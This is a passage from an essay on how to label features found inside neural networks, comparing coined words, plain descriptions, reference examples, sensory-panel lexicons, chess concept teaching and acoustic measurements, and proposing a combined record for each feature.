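One objection to coining words is that English already has enough of them. People usually extend their knowledge by combining familiar words into longer descriptions, and readers can understand "bell-like sounds that beat" without learning a new term. A description can also be translated, disputed and corrected piece by piece.

Experiments give this view considerable support. When Park and colleagues told Mistral in English what kind of answer they wanted, they got 94.8% of the way to the target for short answers, against 95.5% with the new word. For child-friendly answers, English did better, at 85.7% against 69.2%. In *Concept Tokens*, Sastre and Rosá (2026) trained a token on 20 paragraphs defining hallucinations, which are fluent but false answers. Telling a model to avoid the token reduced hallucinated answers from 28.7% to 21.9%, while telling it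 to avoid "hallucinations" reduced them to 19.1%. Both reductions came mostly from the model declining to answer more often.

These comparisons favor English, though, because the researchers created the training material from English instructions or definitions, so English could already express the concept. A fairer test would use a concept that is hard to put into words, and the follow-up by Hewitt and colleagues includes something close to one. They trained a word for answers to which a stronger Gemini model gives a higher probability. No short phrase describes what such answers have in common. With the new word, 66.7% of answers qualified, compared with 28.1% when the prompt contained five examples instead. For short answers, the examples did better, with 92.2% compared with 73.6% for the new word. A new word may therefore help a model most when the concept is hard to describe, although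 this result covers only one such concept.

Hewitt and colleagues accept in the position paper that a description may exist for any concept, but argue that it could be too cumbersome to use. Without the word "house", people would have to explain what they meant every time, and could not form "houseboat" or "courthouse". This is a good argument for naming the few features that researchers discuss constantly, but a weaker one for the thousands of others, because readers must learn each new word and may need it only once. The new words also combined imperfectly. When Park and colleagues asked for short and child-friendly answers together, the score for child-friendliness dropped from 69.2% to 23.4%. Hewitt and colleagues had more success after training with more varied sentences, which raised the average for pairs of words from 52% to 76%.

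*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) makes a more abstract argument against relying on descriptions. It treats a distinction as any way of dividing a network's possible states into two groups. If the number of states is infinite, there are more distinctions than finite descriptions, so some distinctions have no description. In a real network the number of states, $N$, is finite but huge, and there are $2^N$ distinctions. Ten units that can only be on or off have 1,024 states and about $10^{308}$ distinctions, most of which have no short description.

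Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that most of these distinctions are arbitrary and that trained networks may not use any that people cannot describe. The argument also applies to coined words, which are finite strings of letters too, so adding more of them would still leave almost all of the distinctions without a name.

### Whether machine concepts will converge with human ones

The other main objection is that the problem will solve itself. Language models learn mostly from what people write, and they can handle more and more of what people talk about. If this continues, their concepts might end up matching ours. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds that as networks grow, they represent things in increasingly similar ways, even if some learn from text and others from images, because they all model the same reality. Human concepts describe that reality too, so networks might converge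 on them for the same reason.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses the term Explanatory Optimism for the related conjecture that networks have few or no concepts that are both vital to their behaviour and beyond human understanding. The paper treats some version of this conjecture as a prerequisite for interpretability research, which explains why researchers would hope it is true but is not evidence that it is.

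Hewitt and colleagues reply that superhuman systems will widen the gap. They mention AlphaGo, the Go program whose 37th move in a 2016 game against Lee Sedol surprised experts and may have rested on a pattern that no human player had noticed. This is plausible, but a program could also play better without different concepts, by looking further ahead with ideas that every strong player knows. They also point out that changing one meaningless word in a prompt can drastically change a model's response, in ways that people cannot yet explain. This seems the stronger reply because it relies on how existing models work rather than on a forecast.

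The evidence that networks converge with each other is disputed. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger, Wen and Brbić corrected the similarity measures for model size. Larger networks still agreed more about which inputs are close neighbours, but most of the growth in overall similarity disappeared. Shi, Han and colleagues have since shown in *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) that the correction itself can cause this disappearance, and they conclude that the question remains open. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that untrained language models, with random weights, were more alike than trained ones, scoring 0.864 against 0.612 on a common similarity measure. Some of the similarity between trained models therefore probably comes from their shared design.

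Even if networks converged completely, their features might still be hard to label reliably. Pierucci and colleagues note that two networks could arrive at the same concept without people having it. In one small example, Gemma and Gemini both treated the word "lack" as a request for brevity. Both are Google models, so similar training data may explain the match.

According to Pierucci and colleagues, the concepts researchers find in networks are skewed toward familiar ones, because most methods search for concepts people already have. Even when researchers use other methods, they usually keep the results that someone can label. The success of existing words so far is therefore weak evidence that they will be enough to label other features.

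### High-low frequency detectors

Vision researchers coined a name that avoids many of these problems. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes 15 neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. Each responds to an image with fine detail on one side and smooth or coarse patterns on the other. The researchers had not expected to find such neurons. They could easily have mislabeled them "edge detectors" or "boundary detectors", because in photographs a sharp object often stands out against a blurred background.

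To test the name, they generated images from random noise to activate each neuron as strongly as possible, and every image showed the same contrast. They also looked at the photographs that most strongly activated one of the neurons. Many showed the edge of an object, but some showed a change of texture without one, such as the brushed metal of a music player beside its shiny screen. These examples ruled out the name "boundary detector".

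Next, the researchers made artificial patterns and varied the angle of the dividing line and the difference in fineness between the two sides. Each neuron preferred a limited range of angles, and together the 15 neurons covered the full circle. The researchers traced the neurons' inputs to one group of neurons for fine textures and another for coarse ones. They also found similar neurons in three other networks, all about a third of the way through the layers.

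Anyone who doubts what "high-low frequency detector" means can repeat these tests, and neuroscientists have since found the name useful. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) studied mouse neurons that respond to different patterns in two parts of the visual field. Of these neurons, 76.5% preferred finer patterns in one particular part. The existing name gave the researchers a way to describe what the two kinds of neuron share, and they wrote that this preference "closely parallels" high-low frequency detectors. The tests behind the name also made clear that the mouse neurons differ in tolerating shifts in the texture in one part of the field, which is why the researchers coined the term "bipartite invariance".

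The name is a new combination of old words, so it supports the view that existing vocabulary is enough at least as much as the view that new words are needed. It also omits that the inputs for fine textures respond slightly to bright greens and magentas. These neurons were relatively easy to test because researchers can vary fineness and angle one at a time, which is much harder to do with the properties of, say, a style of folk music.

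### What readers still have to learn

Pierucci and colleagues distinguish designation, picking out a representation inside a network, from interpretation, stating what it means in human terms. A coined word designates a feature, but so does the number an SAE gives it, such as "feature 12,345", and neither has a familiar meaning that could mislead readers. A word is easier to remember and to use in a sentence, but a reader who has never seen it would do no better than chance on the reader test.

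A new word can at least make people aware that they don't understand it. Sound engineers gave "bright" a specialised meaning, but other listeners have no reason to suspect this. If the engineers had coined a word instead, they would have had to explain it.

People still need an explanation of a word coined through neologism learning, because they do not receive the same thing from it as the model does. In Park and colleagues' experiment, Mistral received the word as 4,096 numbers, which training had adjusted to produce answers for children. A person sees only the spelling, "~kidmode", and understands it because the researchers built it from two English words. If they had spelled it "~blick", the model would have behaved the same, but the person would have learned nothing. When people have no words for a feature, researchers cannot choose a helpful spelling and have to teach the meaning in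 some other way. Chess researchers, for example, used positions to teach grandmasters concepts from the program AlphaZero.

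## Tying labels to examples and measurements

A label is easier to interpret if readers can check it against something, such as a set of examples or a measurement. People who describe tastes, smells and sounds for a living don't expect a word like "rancid" or "bright" to be clear on its own. They usually make such words reliable in five steps:

1. Choose a short list of words and drop those that overlap.
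2. Define each word.
3. Attach reference examples, which are fixed samples that show what the word is to mean.
4. Train people with the examples until they use the words alike.
5. Measure agreement before and after the training.

### A lexicon for sound

*Speaking about sounds* (Carron, Rotureau and colleagues, 2017) proposes 35 terms for describing sounds, because manufacturers and sound designers lacked a common terminology. It draws on earlier research and interviews with sound practitioners, and illustrates each term with sounds. The online version, *words4sounds.speak*, from the Paris music and sound research institute Ircam, defines a bright sound as one with a lot of high-frequency energy, like a trumpet or a glockenspiel. The examples also include voices and environmental sounds, which should keep users from concluding that "bright" means "like a trumpet".

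In *Listening and Talking About Sound*, Larsson Holmgren, Misdariis and Pauletto (2025) tested 19 of the words on 40 people who had seen neither the definitions nor the examples. The participants, recruited online, listened to 40 everyday sounds, each five seconds long. They rated every sound on eight scales between opposites, such as smooth and rough, and three scales for single words, such as metallic. Three experts who knew the definitions labelled the same sounds independently.

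The researchers took the sounds to which all three experts gave the same label, and counted how many of them at least 26 of the 40 participants labelled the same way. The table shows nine of the words:

| Word | Sounds the experts agreed on | Sounds the participants labelled the same way |
|---|---|---|
| Metallic | 4 | 4 |
| Smooth | 12 | 10 |
| Dull | 7 | 5 |
| Rough | 20 | 13 |
| Rich | 7 | 4 |
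| Bright | 20 | 9 |
| Dry | 15 | 3 |
| Natural | 16 | 3 |
| Nasal | 2 | 0 |

The researchers considered a label understood if the participants matched the experts on at least half of its sounds. By this standard, 13 of 22 labels passed, counting negative labels such as "not metallic" separately. But four of the 13 were negative labels, which fit most sounds, and "warm" and "round" each passed based on only one sound. That leaves seven: smooth, rough, dull, metallic, artificial, rich and dynamic. The standard is also lenient, since a sound could count as a match even if 14 of the 40 participants disagreed about it.

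The participants' comments explain some of the failures. One person took "bright" to mean a sound that made them happy, and another took it to mean a high-frequency sound. Several could connect "nasal" only with a voice. In an earlier study by the same researchers, people used some unclear words more accurately when the words appeared next to their opposites, so feature labels might also work better if they state what they contrast with.

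Ten of the 40 sounds were the lexicon's own examples, and participants did not give the intended word to four of them, the examples for "bright", "warm", "rich" and "strident". The experts and the participants agreed that the "bright" example was rough. Someone who learned "bright" from this clip alone could easily think it meant a different quality, so a word needs several examples that share the quality it names but differ in other ways.

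The test measured how people understand the words without help, so it does not show how much the lexicon improves their understanding. The experts agreed with each other more than the participants did. For dull and bright, the experts scored above 0.4 on Fleiss' kappa and the participants scored below 0.2, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Knowing the definitions may have helped the experts, but they also had more experience with sound. According to the *lexique W4S*, Ircam is still developing tests of whether people understand the lexicon.

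### What training adds

Food researchers train their panels for a long time. *A Standardized Aroma Lexicon and Sensory Wheel for Characterizing Aroma Quality* (2026) describes a panel for doenjang, a Korean soybean paste. Its seven members each had over 200 hours of experience describing foods, but they still trained for about 30 more hours on this product. They revised the definitions and reference samples until everyone agreed on how to use them.

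Panels also drop words that people confuse. In a study of Chardonnay, *Revealing the sensory impact of different levels and combinations of esters*, the researchers removed "stone fruit" and "mango" because people confused them with apple-like fruit and passionfruit. AI labellers can use any word in the language, and normally nobody removes the ones that readers confuse.

Olive oil provides unusually good data, because European law requires trained panels to grade it. Barbieri, Brkić Bubola and colleagues (2020), in *Alignment and Proficiency of Virgin Olive Oil Sensory Panels*, had six panels from six countries taste 334 oils, with 8 to 12 tasters per panel. An oil counted as classified if at least four panels agreed on its grade and its main defect, if any. The panels classified 289 oils, or 87%. They then tasted the other 45 again, this time with reference oils that showed what each defect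 was like, and classified 40 of them, bringing the total to 98.5%.

The first figure is more impressive because it shows what trained people can do with a short list of defined words. The improvement is harder to interpret because Barbieri and colleagues retested only the oils that had caused disagreement, and did not have anyone taste them again without the reference oils. If an oil is so close to the border between two grades that the panels have an even chance of agreeing at each tasting, a second tasting will produce agreement half the time even without the reference oils.

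Reference oils also change. *Formulations of Rancid and Winey-Vinegary Artificial Olfactory Reference Materials (AORMs)* points out that the oil chosen to represent a defect one year has different additional notes from the one chosen the next. Researchers who label audio features have an advantage because a sound file stays the same and is easy to copy. But if they retrain the network, the feature may change, and they will have to check the files against it again.

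Expertise without shared training in words does not seem to be enough to make people agree on descriptions. In *Not All Flavor Expertise Is Equal*, Croijmans and Majid (2016) asked 22 wine experts, 20 coffee experts and 21 novices to describe five wines and five coffees. They measured agreement with Simpson's index, roughly the chance that two people use the same word. On the smell of wine, the wine experts' first descriptions scored 0.09 and the novices' 0.03. On the smell of coffee, the coffee experts scored 0.04 and the novices 0.03, which is not a significant difference. The researchers suggest that wine experts agree more because they write and talk about wine so much.

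Agreement can also be a poor guide to whether descriptions are useful. The wine experts agreed more than the coffee experts about the flavour of coffee, but mostly because they called every coffee bitter or sour, while the coffee experts gave each one a distinct profile. A labeller that writes "bell sounds" for a hundred different features will likewise be very consistent, but its labels won't distinguish those features.

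### Teaching a concept without naming it

If examples convey most of a label's meaning, the word may be unnecessary. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried leaving it out with chess in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. The researchers wanted to find concepts in its network that people do not have and teach them to grandmasters.

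Before AlphaZero moves, it explores many possible continuations and picks the most promising. The researchers compared the network's activity during the chosen continuation with its activity during a worse one. Write $z_t^+$ for the activity after $t$ moves of the chosen continuation and $z_t^-$ for the same point in the worse one. They looked for a direction $v$ that solves

$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^+ \geq v \cdot z_t^- \text{ for every } t$$

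The activity along $v$ is then at least as high at every step of the good plan as at the matching step of the bad one. Because $v = 0$ also satisfies this condition, in practice the condition needs some margin. Keeping the sum of the absolute values of $v$'s entries small makes the concept simple, much like the sparsity penalty in an SAE. The researchers then searched for other positions in which the same $v$ separates good plans from bad ones, and used them as examples for teaching the concept.

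The researchers filtered out useless candidates in two ways. First, they took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right move in a concept's positions, trained it on some of those positions, and checked whether it improved on the rest. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then kept only concepts that they could reconstruct more accurately from the network's activity on AlphaZero's games than from its activity on grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, leaving less than 2% of the original set.

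Neither filter uses words, so a concept without a name is as likely to pass as one with a name. This is an advantage over filtering audio features by how well they match captions. However, the first filter selects concepts that a neural network can learn, and people may find different concepts easy to learn.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the study. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. They solved one set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same set, and then solved a new set. They never saw a label for any concept. The table shows how often they found AlphaZero's move:

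| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four improved, but the evidence is weaker than it looks from the totals. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If rises and falls were equally likely, eight or more rises in ten changes would happen about 5% of the time. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero, but this standard error doesn't seem to fit their other figures. With eight rises, two falls and a net gain of 11 puzzles, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.32. That puts the gain at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is still unlikely to be pure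 chance.

A bigger problem is that the study had no control group. The solutions were full of quiet, surprising moves, so someone who has just studied a dozen of them may look for such moves in the next set without having learned any particular concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but think top players are less susceptible because they look for unusual ideas anyway. A control group could have studied AlphaZero's solutions for unrelated concepts and then taken the same test.

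The researchers did include such a comparison when they taught the weaker version of AlphaZero. It improved much more after training on a concept's positions than after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. But training on a concept also helped it with random positions, so part of the benefit was general. The grandmasters' improvement may well have been partly general too.

The study is still the best evidence that people can learn a network's concept without a word for it, because the researchers found the concepts hard to label "without oversimplifying them". They describe two puzzles for one concept. In the first, White provokes a small weakness to prepare a queen sacrifice, and in the second, White prepares to give up a pawn near its own king. The researchers admit that what the two puzzles have in common may not be clear. One grandmaster nevertheless went from zero to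 two correct answers out of four on this concept.

Without a word for a concept, it is hard to know what someone has learned from examples. Two people can draw different rules from the same examples, and both rules may fit most new cases. Each grandmaster studied different concepts, so the researchers could not check whether two of them had learned the same thing.

The need for such methods may grow as networks improve. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) could read human concepts such as control of the centre from the early layers of a strong chess network with up to 85% accuracy, but from deeper layers with only 50 to 65% accuracy. The deeper layers may use concepts that people lack, or may drop information that no longer matters for choosing a move.

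### Labelling by measurement

Researchers can also tie a feature to a measured quantity. Paek and colleagues trained SAEs on the compressed audio produced by three networks and used standard software to measure the pitch, loudness and spectral centroid of about 31 hours of music. They divided pitch into 66 steps and the other two measures into 20 levels each.

Next, they trained a simple classifier to predict each measure from the SAE features. For every feature $j$ and every level $k$, the classifier learns a weight $W_{kj}$. A feature with the value $f_j$ adds $W_{kj} f_j$ to the score for level $k$, and the classifier predicts the level with the highest score. For example, a feature with the value 2 and a weight of 0.8 for the note C5 adds 1.6 to the score for C5. The weights serve as the label. They show which pitches, loudnesses and centroids a feature counts for or against, and their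 meaning doesn't depend on the reader's expertise or language.

The classifier found the right pitch 75 to 87% of the time. For loudness, it was right 56 to 63% of the time on one network and 17 to 49% on the other two. For timbre, it was right 17 to 46% of the time. An answer one level off counted as wrong, which makes the lower figures look worse than they are. But the levels for loudness and timbre were equally wide, so some probably contained far more music than others, and a classifier could have done fairly well by always choosing the most common level.

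Paek and colleagues also used the weights in reverse, adding the weights for a chosen level of a property to the features and turning the result back into sound. The chosen property changed and the others stayed largely the same, although the researchers report no success rate. This tests whether the weights describe what the features do, not just what they occur with.

The method only works if somebody has already invented a suitable measure. Paek and colleagues use the spectral centroid to represent all of timbre, and they call it a simplified proxy. Suppose a note consists of 200, 400 and 600 Hz at equal strength, so its centroid is 400 Hz. Removing the middle frequency leaves the centroid unchanged, but the note loses its second harmonic and will probably sound more hollow. The centroid label would be the same for both notes, even for a feature that responds to hollowness.

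Even a good measure may describe only part of a feature. A measure that correlates with a feature's activity at 0.7 accounts for 49% of the variation and leaves the rest unexplained. But the researcher can tell from the correlation that about half is missing, which they couldn't tell from a phrase like "bright sounds".

### A complete record for one feature

A phrase, examples and measurements have different weaknesses, so an important feature should have all three. The table shows a possible record for the MusicGen feature that responds to beating, bell-like sounds. Singh and colleagues supplied the basic description, but the other entries and all the figures are invented for illustration.

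| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Provisional phrase | Bell-like sounds that beat, about 3 to 8 times a second |
| Positive examples | 12 clips, three from each quarter of the feature's activity range, including church bells, chimes and synthesisers |
| Near misses | 12 clips of steady bells, beating guitar strings, and steady bells with the volume turned up and down |
| Acoustic measures | Rate and depth of the pulsing and length of the decay, which together account for 60% of the variation in activity |
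| Effect of changing the feature | Raising it makes generated bells pulse, but does not affect generated guitars |
| Reader's test | New readers pick the active clip over a near miss 62% of the time with the phrase alone and 84% with the examples as well |

The phrase makes the feature searchable and takes one request to a language model to produce. It is provisional because any of the other entries may show it is wrong.

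The positive examples show how bell-like a sound must be to activate the feature, which the phrase doesn't specify. They span the feature's full range of activity, so readers also hear sounds that activate it only weakly. Finding the clips takes almost no extra work once researchers have recorded the feature's activity.

The near misses show where the label stops applying. The bells with changing volume, for example, pulse without beating. If the feature also responds to them, "beating" is the wrong word and "pulsing" would be better. A similarity search can find most near misses, but someone has to devise and make the more specific ones. Listening to 12 examples and 12 near misses, at ten seconds each, takes four minutes per feature. For the 4,697 features left after filtering in the MusicGen study, this adds up to about 313 hours.

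Acoustic measures replace vague words with numbers. When two tones with frequencies $f_1$ and $f_2$ and strengths $a_1$ and $a_2$ beat, their combined strength rises and falls $|f_1 - f_2|$ times a second, between $|a_1 - a_2|$ and $a_1 + a_2$. Tones of 440 and 445 Hz with strengths of 1 and 0.5 therefore pulse five times a second between 0.5 and 1.5. A program can measure this in every clip with little computation. In the invented record, the measures leave 40% of the variation unexplained, perhaps because none of them captures what makes a sound bell-like.

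Changing the feature shows what the network uses it for. If raising it had made the music slower and more solemn, the label would have to mention that, even if every clip that activated it contained bells. Generating twenty clips per feature would produce about 260 hours of music for the whole set, and a person or a model would then have to describe the differences.

Only the reader's test shows whether the other parts of the record work. Here, readers do little better than guessing (50%) with the phrase alone, and much better when they also see the examples. A researcher could then improve the phrase or warn readers not to rely on it. If readers had scored 84% with the phrase alone, the examples would have been unnecessary.

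The test also takes by far the most time. Suppose ten people make 20 choices each with the phrase alone, and ten others do the same with both the phrase and the examples. At 20 seconds of listening per choice, this takes 2.2 hours per feature and over 10,000 hours for all 4,697, or about five years of full-time work for one person. AI readers would require much less human labor, but their scores are a guide to how well the record works for people only if somebody has compared them with people's scores.

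It therefore makes sense to produce the phrase, clips and measurements automatically for every feature and run the human test on only a few. Testing 100 random features would take about 220 hours and estimate the failure rate across all labels to within about ten percentage points. Each feature that an auditor intends to rely on should also have its own test.

### When people cannot perceive what the examples share

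The grandmasters could see every piece on the board, but readers may not be able to perceive what a feature's examples have in common. If they can't, they will score near 50% however good the phrase and the clips are.

When people can't perceive the property a feature responds to, a measurement can sometimes provide the label. For example, a feature might respond to notes that are all on time to within a thousandth of a second. Nobody can hear this directly, but a program can measure it, so "timing errors below one millisecond" is a good label. In other cases, researchers may be able to convert the property into one that people can perceive, as biologists do when they slow down recordings of bat calls until people can hear them.

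If no known measure tracks the feature either, people may still be able to describe its effects. It is useful for an auditor to know that raising a feature makes a network refuse requests, even if the auditor doesn't know what activates the feature. If the effects make no sense to people, the record contains only the feature's number and its activity on past inputs. Software can still raise an alarm when the feature becomes active, but nobody can predict which inputs will set off the alarm.
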